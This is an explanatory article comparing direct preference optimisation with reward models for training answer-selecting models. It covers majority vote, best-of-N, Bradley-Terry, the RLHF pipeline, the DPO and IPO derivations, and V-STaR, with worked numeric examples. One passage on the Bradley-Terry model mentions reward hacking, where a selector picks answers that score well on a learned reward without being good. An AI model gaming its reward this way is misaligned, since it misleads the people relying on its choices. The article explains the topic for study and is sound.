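# Training a model to judge or select answers: direct preference optimisation compared with reward models

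## What does a selecting model do, and what can it be trained on?

A selecting model, or selector, takes a question and several candidate answers and picks one. Large language models sample text at random, so repeated runs on the same question give different answers, some right and some wrong. A system that can return only one answer needs a way to choose it. Developers also use selectors while training other models, to grade outputs that people don't have time to read.

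Engineers can make a selecting model in several ways. They can fit a reward model, which outputs a number for each answer, to examples of better and worse answers. They can also train a language model on the same examples by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A third option is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received higher rewards.

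### Eight answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a language model how many ways five people can sit around a circular table, if rotations count as the same arrangement. The right answer is 24. The model produces eight answers. The first ends with 60, five end with 120 (the count for a straight row, which counts rotations as different), and two end with 24.

The simplest rule returns the first sample, 60. Majority vote, or self-consistency, groups the candidates by final answer and returns the most frequent one, which here is 120, with a support count of five. Despite the name, the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half. Best-of-N generates N candidates and returns the one that a selector ranks highest, which would be 24 with a good selector. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, for example, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled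 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest score from a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

No selector could return 24 if none of the eight candidates had reached it. The share of questions with at least one correct candidate, called coverage or pass@N, is therefore a ceiling on the accuracy of any selection method. The vote can fall far short of that ceiling. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 samples from a small Llama model on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer was present on 88% of the problems, but the vote returned it on only 45%, a level it had roughly reached by 64 samples. As samples accumulate, the vote converges on the model's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, more sampling makes the vote more likely to return it, even though the chance that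 the pool contains a correct candidate also rises.

A majority-wrong question is one on which the most frequent answer is wrong but at least one candidate is right. These are the only questions on which a selector can gain on the vote, and it can do so only by an override, a choice of some answer other than the majority's. On questions where the majority is right, every override is a mistake. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, state the two requirements together: a selector has to agree with the majority when it is correct and find the minority answer when it is not. In symbols, let p be the share of questions on which the vote is right and q the share that are majority-wrong. The selector beats the vote only if

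q × (fraction of majority-wrong questions it gets right) > p × (fraction of right majorities it overrides).

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on three sets of competition problems. They then used the same model to choose among the solutions, first with a prompt alone and then after reinforcement learning on selection tasks.

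| Accuracy, % | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 |
| Selector, prompt only | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 |
| Selector after training | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 |
| Ceiling (pass@8) | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

On AIME 2025, only 7.4% of the questions were majority-wrong. A selector that solved half of those would lose the entire gain if it also overrode about 7% of the correct majorities. The untrained selector scored 38.3%, which means it overrode at least a quarter of them. Training removed this loss, but the trained selector's margin over the vote on the two AIME sets is under two points, which is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The HMMT result is more informative. The vote did no better there than a single sample, more than a quarter of the questions were majority-wrong, and the trained selector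 gained eleven points.

### Three forms of selector

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of selector. A pointwise selector scores each answer alone, a pairwise selector compares two answers, and a listwise selector takes the whole list as input. A reward model is normally pointwise. A judge, meaning a selector that writes its verdict (and often its reasons) as text, can take any of the three forms.

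A reward model takes little computation to score an answer on its own, because it needs only one pass through the network. Montgomery and colleagues found that scoring 32 solutions took 2% of the computation used to generate them. A judge that wrote out its reasoning once for each solution took over 50% more computation than generating the solutions. But the reward model's scores were not good enough to use alone. On AIME 2025, best-of-32 with their 1.5-billion-parameter reward model reached 60.8%, against 66.6% for the vote. Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, then choosing the answer with the highest total, reached 68.8%.

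Ties are a further problem when a judge writes scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same mark leaves the choice to chance, for an expected quality of about 0.74. He also tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. When it marked each answer alone on a scale of 0 to 100, it used only about 20 distinct values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the two answers directly, only 3.9% tied, and it captured 61.2% of the possible gain over random choice, up from 21.1%. Some of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately bad one, which inflates both percentages, and the advantage did not always carry over to choosing among four answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a study of machine-written mathematical proofs,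 similarly reports that ranking eight proofs through pairwise comparisons worked better than marking each one as correct or incorrect or grading it from 0 to 7.

The number of calls needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the number of candidates, and even a knockout tournament among 64 candidates takes 63 comparisons in six rounds. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) instead gave a reasoning model up to sixteen solutions at once and asked for the index of the best, which reduces 64 candidates to one in five calls over two rounds. On 256 competition problems with 64 candidates each, the vote scored 68.4%, a judge that assessed each solution alone scored 69.1%, and the same judge comparing lists scored 72.1%. A 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 66.8%, partly, they suggest, because its training data came from a different distribution. Accuracy stayed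 at 72.1% when the judge compared only two solutions at a time, so the benefit in this experiment seems to have come from comparing solutions at all, and longer lists mainly saved calls.

### Preference pairs and their labels

A selecting model is usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. One question can supply many pairs. In the seating example, matching each of the two right answers with each of the six wrong ones gives twelve. What the model learns depends on who or what decides which output is preferred.

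For mathematics and code, the label can come from a known answer or from unit tests, which are small programs that check whether submitted code behaves correctly. Montgomery and colleagues took 32,000 mathematics problems, collected one solution from each of ten models, and used software to compare the final answers with the reference answer. They threw out problems on which all ten solutions were right or all ten were wrong, because a pair needs one of each. Such labels are easy to produce and mostly reliable, but they reflect only what was checked. A solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct, as Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021. Unit tests are noisier, because a program with a bug can pass a short test suite and a correct program can fail over formatting.

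Many tasks, such as dialogue and summarisation, have no answer key, so developers have traditionally shown human annotators two outputs and asked which is better. A stronger language model can replace the annotators at much lower cost, but its errors then enter the labels. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in the factual-accuracy part of *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models, by asking two models separately and keeping a label only where both agreed.

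The last source is a vote among the candidates, which needs neither a key nor a second model. Malik and colleagues used one to propose right and wrong answers for the mathematics part of their test set, then checked every item by hand. Without that check, a vote in the seating example would label the five candidates that end in 120 as better than the other three. Of the fifteen resulting pairs, ten would place 120 above the correct 24, and five would place one wrong answer above another. Adding more voters does not help if they tend to make the same mistake.

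### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit a reward model to pairs, one needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Say that A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that A wins 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%.

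Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for one pair is −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if A is labelled as preferred and 1.70 if B is. The pull on the scores is also about four and a half times as strong in the second case, so a pair whose label contradicts the current scores changes the model much more than a pair whose label confirms them. The loss is the same whether the scores or the label are wrong.

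*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. The same loss works when "preferred" means "correct", as in the reward model of Montgomery and colleagues, which compares every correct solution in a group with every incorrect one. A model can also be trained without pairs, by learning from single labelled answers to predict whether each is right.

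The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question does not change the result, so a score has no meaning by itself, and training does not make scores comparable across questions. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt whether a true numerical reward even exists when people supply only comparisons. This hardly matters for picking one answer to one question, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. But they warn that a large N raises the risk of reward hacking, in which the selector picks answers that score well on the learned reward without being good.

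### The RLHF pipeline

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for making language models more useful and agreeable to their users. It has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Developers train a language model on examples of good responses until it follows instructions.
2. Reward modelling. They sample pairs of responses from this model, collect preferences between them, and fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.
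3. Reinforcement learning. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The third stage includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after the first stage. For a single response y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

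r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π is the probability of the response under the model in training, π_ref its probability under the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response twenty times as probable as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, and a reward of 2.0 counts as 1.7. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

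RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

### Two meanings of "using a reward model"

A developer who wants a selector can use a reward model in two ways. The reward model can be the selector itself, scoring the candidates for each question so that the system can return the top one. It can also provide the reward for training a separate judge, by grading the judge's outputs during training. The trained judge then chooses among candidates without the reward model. The literature often uses the same phrase for both, so a finding that DPO does better or worse than "a reward model" may compare it with a different selector or with a different way of training the same judge.

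A reward model that selects answers well is not necessarily good for training another model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models as best-of-16 selectors, and scores on their test set predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to supply the reward in PPO training. Once a reward model was reasonably good, its test score did little to predict the results of this training, and some of the highest scorers gave poor results because they came from a different model lineage than the model being trained. Those PPO runs trained a general assistant, so the result applies to judges only by analogy, but it is a reason not to choose a reward model for training a judge based on how well it selects answers.

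Reinforcement learning can also train a judge without a reward model. In the 2026 experiment on eight candidates, Toshniwal and colleagues first used a symbolic checker or unit tests to label every candidate correct or incorrect, then rewarded the judge for outputting the index of a correct one.

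## How does DPO differ from fitting a reward model?

DPO works without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry loss that developers use to fit one. A reward model directly outputs the score that goes into this loss, whereas DPO calculates the score from how much training has changed the probability of a text. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's score from the reinforcement learning objective used in RLHF.

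### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the penalised reward that RLHF maximises,

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

averaged over responses drawn from π. Suppose for the moment that the reward r is known and that π can be any distribution. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of ln(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

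The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise equals the KL divergence between π and π*, minus ln Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β).

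Suppose the seating question has only two possible responses, 24 and 120. The reference model gives 24 a probability of 0.25 and 120 a probability of 0.75. The reward is 1.2 for 24 and 0.4 for 120. With β = 1, the optimal model gives 24 a probability of 0.43, so the wrong answer, 120, is still more likely despite its lower reward. With β = 0.1, the probability of 24 rises to 0.999.

For real text nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the formula for the reward:

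r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the difference in rewards that the Bradley-Terry model uses. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios are 0.53 for the response 24 and −0.27 for the response 120, and ln Z is 0.67. Adding 0.67 to each gives the rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, but the difference is 0.8 with or without ln Z.

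The last step replaces the unknown optimum π* with the model in training, π, and adjusts that model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

L_DPO = −ln σ( β ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model.

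### The same loss with a different score

The reward-model loss is −ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). Both methods therefore use a logistic loss that depends only on the difference between two scores.

| | Preferred score | Rejected score | Difference | Preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| DPO with β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +3 and −5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

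A log-ratio of +3 for the preferred response means that training has made it about 20 times as probable as it was, and a log-ratio of −5 for the rejected response means that training has reduced its probability to about 1/150 of what it was. Log-ratios of −2 and −10 would give the same loss, even though both responses would be less probable than before, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

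In theory, DPO loses no generality by using this score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written as a log-ratio after a shift that depends only on the prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. The shift does not change the predicted preferences or the optimal model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the reward-model loss has a finite minimum. Both results assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. Neither assumption holds with a real network and a limited set of pairs, so the form of the score can affect the result.

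*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of scorer, trained from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text, so a training step that raises one response's score also tends to raise the scores of responses with similar representations. The implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens (word fragments) in the response, so a step that raises one response's score can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it.

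The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this reward is undefined for a text to which the reference model gives zero probability, and poorly calibrated where that probability is small. The probability of a long answer as an exact string is always small, and its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a 500-token solution by only 0.01, the solution's log-ratio is 5, the same magnitude as that of the rejected response in the table. Many tiny changes of style can therefore shift the log-ratio as much as one decisive change in content.

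### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO as a way to train models that write answers, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the classifier's scores. In a second task, summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with each method at its best setting.

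The dialogue experiment comes closer to testing selection. Single answers from a DPO-trained model did as well as or better than the answers that a reward model fitted to preference pairs chose from sets of 128. The DPO model only generated answers, so the result shows that DPO can remove some of the need for a selector, but not that a DPO-trained model can pick the best of 128 answers that another model wrote.

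Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024; current version covers work up to September 2025) concludes that DPO takes less compute and is more stable to train than classic RLHF, but is weaker on unfamiliar inputs and more sensitive to noisy preference pairs.

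### The gradient and its weight

The gradient determines the direction and size of each training step. Write r̂_w and r̂_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected texts. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β × σ( r̂_l − r̂_w ) × [ ∇ ln π(y_w|x) − ∇ ln π(y_l|x) ].

Training moves against the gradient, so a step increases the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) is a weight between 0 and 1 that is largest on pairs where the model's current ranking disagrees most with the label. With the implicit rewards of 0.3 and −0.5 from the table, the weight is 0.31. If the label were reversed, it would be 0.69. The gradient for a reward model contains a weight with the same formula, computed from the reward model's scores.

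Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight was necessary. When they trained a model without it, simply raising the log-probability of preferred texts and lowering that of rejected ones, the model produced long runs of the same word on the Reddit task.

"Ranks" here refers to the implicit reward, which can disagree with the plain probability. Before the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, even if the model assigns the rejected text a thousand times the probability of the preferred one. The disagreement can remain after training. Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected text about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one, a gap of 10 in log-probability. If training produces log-ratios of +3 for the preferred text and −5 for the rejected one, the gap shrinks by 8.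 The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the rejected text is still about seven times as probable. A developer who uses a DPO-trained model as a selector therefore has to decide whether to rank by implicit reward or by plain probability.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* that an imbalance in DPO's gradient is the root cause of its sensitivity to noisy data and unfamiliar inputs. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses and find that the two derivatives differ in size. If the preferred response is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the derivative for the rejected response is ten times as large. A reward model's loss has derivatives of equal size with respect to its two scores. However, DPO's derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are also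 equal in size, so the imbalance depends on the choice of variable. The analysis also assumes that updating one response barely affects the others, which is doubtful for two solutions to the same problem that share most of their steps.

### Candidate answers or verdicts as the paired texts

The DPO loss applies to any two texts that follow the same prompt. For a selector, this leaves two quite different designs.

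The paired texts can be the candidate answers themselves. In the seating example, the prompt is the question, the preferred text is a solution that ends in 24, and the rejected text is one that ends in 120. After training, the developer uses the model as a pointwise selector by computing its likelihood of each new candidate, usually relative to the reference model, and returning the candidate with the highest score. V-STaR, which trains a verifier on a model's own correct and incorrect solutions, uses DPO in this way.

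The paired texts can instead be verdicts about the candidates. The prompt contains the question and both solutions, marked A and B. If A is the solution that ends in 24, the preferred text is "A is better" and the rejected text is "B is better", perhaps with reasons before the verdict. After training, the model reads new candidates and writes a verdict. Con-J, a judge trained on pairs of its own written judgements, works this way. The loss changes the probability of verdicts and does not directly make the model more likely to write the better solution itself.

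| | Reward model | DPO on candidate answers | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for choosing | Number from a linear layer | β × log-ratio of the answer's probability | The verdict that the model writes |
| Networks used in training | One | Two: trained model and reference model | Two: trained model and reference model |
| Work at selection time | One pass per answer | One pass per answer through each network | One written verdict per comparison, from the trained model alone |

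DPO's reputation for saving memory comes from a comparison with full RLHF. According to the survey, PPO keeps four models in memory during training and DPO keeps two. But a developer who wants only a selector can stop after fitting the reward model, which keeps only one in memory. Selecting answers with DPO also takes more computation than using a reward model, because both the trained model and the reference model have to score every new candidate. Dropping the reference model during scoring halves that computation, but answers are then ranked by plain probability instead of implicit reward.

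Some designs fall between these types. Razin and colleagues describe a reward model whose score is the probability a language model gives to the token "Yes" when asked whether an answer is good. Although this resembles a judge, they class it as an explicit reward model, and their main conclusions about explicit reward models also held for it.

### A verdict of one token

The difference between DPO and ordinary training is easiest to see when the verdict is a single token, A or B. The following result is an original derivation from the DPO loss, not a published finding.

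Let ℓ be the model's log-odds of A for a given input, ln( π(A|x) / π(B|x) ), and let ℓ_ref be the same quantity for the reference model. If the label is A, the difference between the implicit rewards is

β ln( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β ln( π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) = β(ℓ − ℓ_ref).

The loss is −ln σ( β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) ) for a pair labelled A and −ln σ( −β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) ) for a pair labelled B. This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label, except that the predictor is β times the change in log-odds from the reference model.

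Now suppose that the same input appears many times in the training data and carries the label A in a share q of cases. The average loss is lowest when σ( β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) ) = q, which gives

ℓ = ℓ_ref + logit(q) / β, where logit(q) = ln( q / (1 − q) ).

For q = 0.7, logit(q) is 0.85. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the log-odds of A are 8.5 and its probability is about 0.9998. Cross-entropy training, which maximises the probability of the labelled verdict, would settle at 0.70. So would a reward model fitted to the same labels, since it would learn a score difference of 0.85 and σ(0.85) is 0.70. Dividing by β causes the sharpening. With β = 0.5 the probability would be 0.84, and with β = 1 it would be 0.70.

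The derivation assumes that all the probability lies on the two verdict tokens, that the model can set the log-odds for each input freely, and that training runs to the minimum with no other restraint. In practice, developers stop early, and a network that adjusts its verdict on one input also changes its verdicts on similar ones. The loss pushes the model towards a limit of 0.9998, but a particular training run may not reach it.

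An initial leaning in the reference model carries over to the trained judge. If the reference model gives A a probability of only 0.1, a 70% majority of labels for A still raises the judge's probability of A to 0.998. But if the labels favour A by only 55% to 45%, that probability rises only to 0.45, and the judge continues to pick B.

The same sharpening occurs in RLHF, which has the same optimum. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the KL penalty keeps the trained model from reproducing the proportions in the labels even if the reward model is perfect. In their example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the language model's preference is 90% to 10%. In the one-token formula, a β of about 0.39 would have that effect. They call the extreme case, in which the minority preference all but disappears,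 preference collapse. They propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied responses, which reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% in tests on two small models.

Sharpening can be useful or harmless. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, without asserting it in half of its answers. A judge that only has to name the better answer picks A whether A's probability is 0.70 or 0.9998. The difference matters when someone reads that probability as confidence, or samples several verdicts to see whether they agree. Samples would reveal that the labels were divided at 0.70, but almost never at 0.9998. Someone with the reference model can still recover the 70%, because multiplying the change in log-odds by β gives 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 70%.

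### Labels that never disagree

As q approaches 1, logit(q) grows without limit. If every label for an input is A, no finite log-odds minimises the DPO loss, because widening the gap between A and B always lowers the loss further. Raising β does not bound the gap. Reward models and cross-entropy training have the same problem, because all three use a logistic loss.

Most pairs in preference data have only one label, so unanimous labels are the normal case. Even with more labels, disagreement may not show up. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that people prefer 80% of the time. The chance that three independent labels all favour it is 51%. When the labels are unanimous, DPO's optimum gives the rejected response zero probability, however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

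Standard RLHF has some protection against this. In theory, a reward model fitted to unanimous labels should also learn an infinite score gap, but developers regularise it and it underfits, so the gap stays finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final model near the reference, and that DPO loses this benefit because it skips the reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument. But the protection is weak when β is small. With β = 0.1, a modest score gap of 1 becomes a gap of 10 in log-odds. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the final model then favours the higher-scoring one with probability 0.99995.

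Their own solution is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which they first proposed in 2023. They describe DPO and RLHF as maximising the average of a function Ψ of the preference probability, minus a KL penalty of strength τ, which has the same role as β. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF correspond to Ψ(q) = logit(q), which has no upper limit. On that scale, moving from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as moving from 50% to 91%. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always retains some force. The resulting loss for one pair is

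( ln( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) − ln( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2τ) )².

The IPO loss is a squared error whose target is a shift of 1/(2τ) in the log-ratio of the two texts' probabilities from its starting value. The target is 5 when τ = 0.1, and the loss rises again if the shift is larger. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that, with two possible responses, unanimous labels and a neutral reference model, IPO ends with a probability of σ(0.5/τ) for the preferred response, or 0.993 when τ = 0.1. Under DPO, that probability goes to 1 for every value of τ.

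The one-token derivation extends to IPO with mixed labels. The average loss is lowest at a shift of (q − 0.5)/τ, which gives the following probabilities of A for a neutral reference model.

| Share of labels for A | Cross-entropy | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.9998 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.90 | above 0.999999 | 0.98 |
| 100% | tends to 1 | tends to 1 | 0.993 |

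IPO therefore softens the sharpening but does not reproduce the label proportions either, except by a lucky choice of τ.

The direct evidence in the 2024 paper comes only from toy problems, with no experiments on language models. In one problem, the model had to choose among three options after training on one comparison of each pair. DPO converged to choosing the winner with certainty at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as the penalty grew. In another, DPO reduced the probability of an option that had never won a comparison to zero, again at every penalty strength.

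*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a version of IPO in safety training, partly because it can represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO for theoretical work because its optimum has an explicit formula in terms of the preferences, the reference model and how developers sampled the responses being compared.

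The fixed target can also leave a selector favouring the wrong answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected text by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, a model with an IPO loss of zero on that pair still assigns the rejected text a higher probability. Suppose a judge starts with log-odds of −6 for A, so it picks B almost every time. With τ = 0.1 and every label in favour of A, IPO raises the log-odds to −1 and stops, and the judge still picks B about 73% of the time. DPO training on the same labels would eventually make the judge favour A.

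## Can a DPO-trained model's likelihoods rank candidate answers?

A DPO-trained model's likelihoods can rank candidate answers well when the candidates closely resemble the training pairs. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) showed this for school mathematics and short programs. Later experiments, mostly on chat data, found that these models score answers less accurately when the wording is unfamiliar, and that a reward model trained on the same pairs often does better.

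### Training the V-STaR verifier

V-STaR builds on STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method in which a language model writes solutions to training problems and then trains on the correct ones. STaR discards the incorrect solutions. V-STaR uses them to train a second model, the verifier, which later chooses among candidates. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the solutions that come with the training set. The result is the first generator.
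2. Sample 16 solutions to each training problem. Label each one by checking its final answer against the known answer or, for code, by running test cases.
3. Add the correct solutions to the generator's training data, and all the solutions to the verifier's.
4. Fine-tune the pretrained model again on the enlarged data to get a better generator, and return to step 2. Stop after three rounds, which yield 48 solutions per problem.
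5. Pair every correct solution with every incorrect solution to the same problem, and train the verifier on the pairs by DPO. The first generator is both the starting point and the reference model.

At test time, the final generator writes the candidates and the verifier ranks them by its plain likelihood of each solution, V(y|x). DPO trained a different quantity, the log-ratio of that likelihood to the reference model's.

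Hosseini and colleagues give two reasons for the design. The first is that incorrect solutions show the generator's typical mistakes, and later rounds add harder examples because the generator has improved. The second is that DPO replaces two losses with one. Cobbe and colleagues trained their 2021 verifier to predict the text of solutions (a language-modelling loss) and whether each was correct (a classification loss). In DPO, staying near the reference model takes the place of the language-modelling loss, and comparing pairs takes the place of the classification loss. Only the second reason favours DPO over a classifier, since a classifier also learns from incorrect solutions.

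### Results on mathematics and code

Hosseini and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They tested the models on held-out problems from both sets, on 150 of the easiest problems in the MATH competition set, and on the programming tasks in HumanEval.

With 64 candidates to choose from, V-STaR scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier self-improvement and verification methods on mathematics, and 4 to 12 points higher on code. Not all of this gain comes from DPO, because the self-improvement baselines returned one sample with no selector, and the verification baseline already had a DPO verifier but a weaker generator.

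These Best-of-64 scores are averages over every possible subset of 64 from a pool of 128 candidates. Sort N candidates from the highest verifier score to the lowest, and let α_i be 1 if the candidate with i others above it is correct and 0 if not. That candidate wins a subset of size k only if the other k − 1 members all rank below it, so

Best-of-k = Σ_i C(N − i − 1, k − 1) α_i / C(N, k),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. In the seating example, two of the eight candidates are correct. If the verifier ranks them first and fourth, Best-of-4 is (35 + 4)/70, or 56%, compared with 25% for a random choice.

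Hosseini and colleagues ran a cleaner test of DPO by comparing it with a classifier-style verifier trained on the same solutions. On GSM8K, the classifier made poor use of more than four candidates, whereas the DPO verifier kept improving up to about 16. On MBPP, the classifier did worse than the DPO verifier above 16 candidates. To save computation, they trained both verifiers with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and keeps its original weights fixed. Their evidence for DPO's advantage is limited to LoRA training, and full fine-tuning could change which verifier does better.

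The verifier also beat majority vote on GSM8K, although the gap began to narrow slightly with more than 64 candidates. Weighting the vote by verifier scores did not help, whereas it had helped Montgomery and colleagues, who used a reward model's scores. The kind of score may explain the difference. Likelihoods of whole solutions can differ by factors of thousands, so using them directly as weights can let one candidate outweigh all the others.

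Within 2,000 training updates, the V-STaR verifier's Best-of-64 accuracy rose considerably, but the accuracy of its own single answers began to fall. A developer who follows V-STaR therefore has to keep two models, one to generate answers and one to select among them.

### Ranking by likelihood or by log-ratio

Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward r̂ gives

ln V(y|x) = r̂(x, y)/β + ln π_ref(y|x).

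DPO trains only the first term. The second stays constant during training, and it depends heavily on a text's length and wording.

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. No factor exceeds 1, so an extra token can never raise the product and nearly always lowers it. If a verifier uses this probability to rank two solutions to the seating problem, and the correct one is longer, the extra length tends to count against it.

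| Solution | Tokens | Reference log-probability | Log-ratio after DPO | Verifier log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 120 | 60 | −18 | −2 | −20 | −0.33 |
| Ends in 24 | 100 | −25 | +3 | −22 | −0.22 |

DPO has moved both solutions in the right direction, and the log-ratio ranks the correct one first, but the model still gives the wrong one about seven times the likelihood. Dividing each solution's log-likelihood by its number of tokens gives the right order here, but predictable padding raises a per-token average. If the wrong solution also restated the question in 50 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.01, its average would rise to −0.19 and it would rank first again.

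Wording has a similar effect, because a model divides its probability among all the ways of writing the same step. Suppose that at one point in the solution it gives "4!" a probability of 0.60, the incorrect "5!" a probability of 0.30, and the unusual but correct "four factorial" a probability of 0.01. Compared with "4!", the incorrect "5!" lowers the log-probability by 0.7, while the correct "four factorial" lowers it by 4.1, about six times as much.

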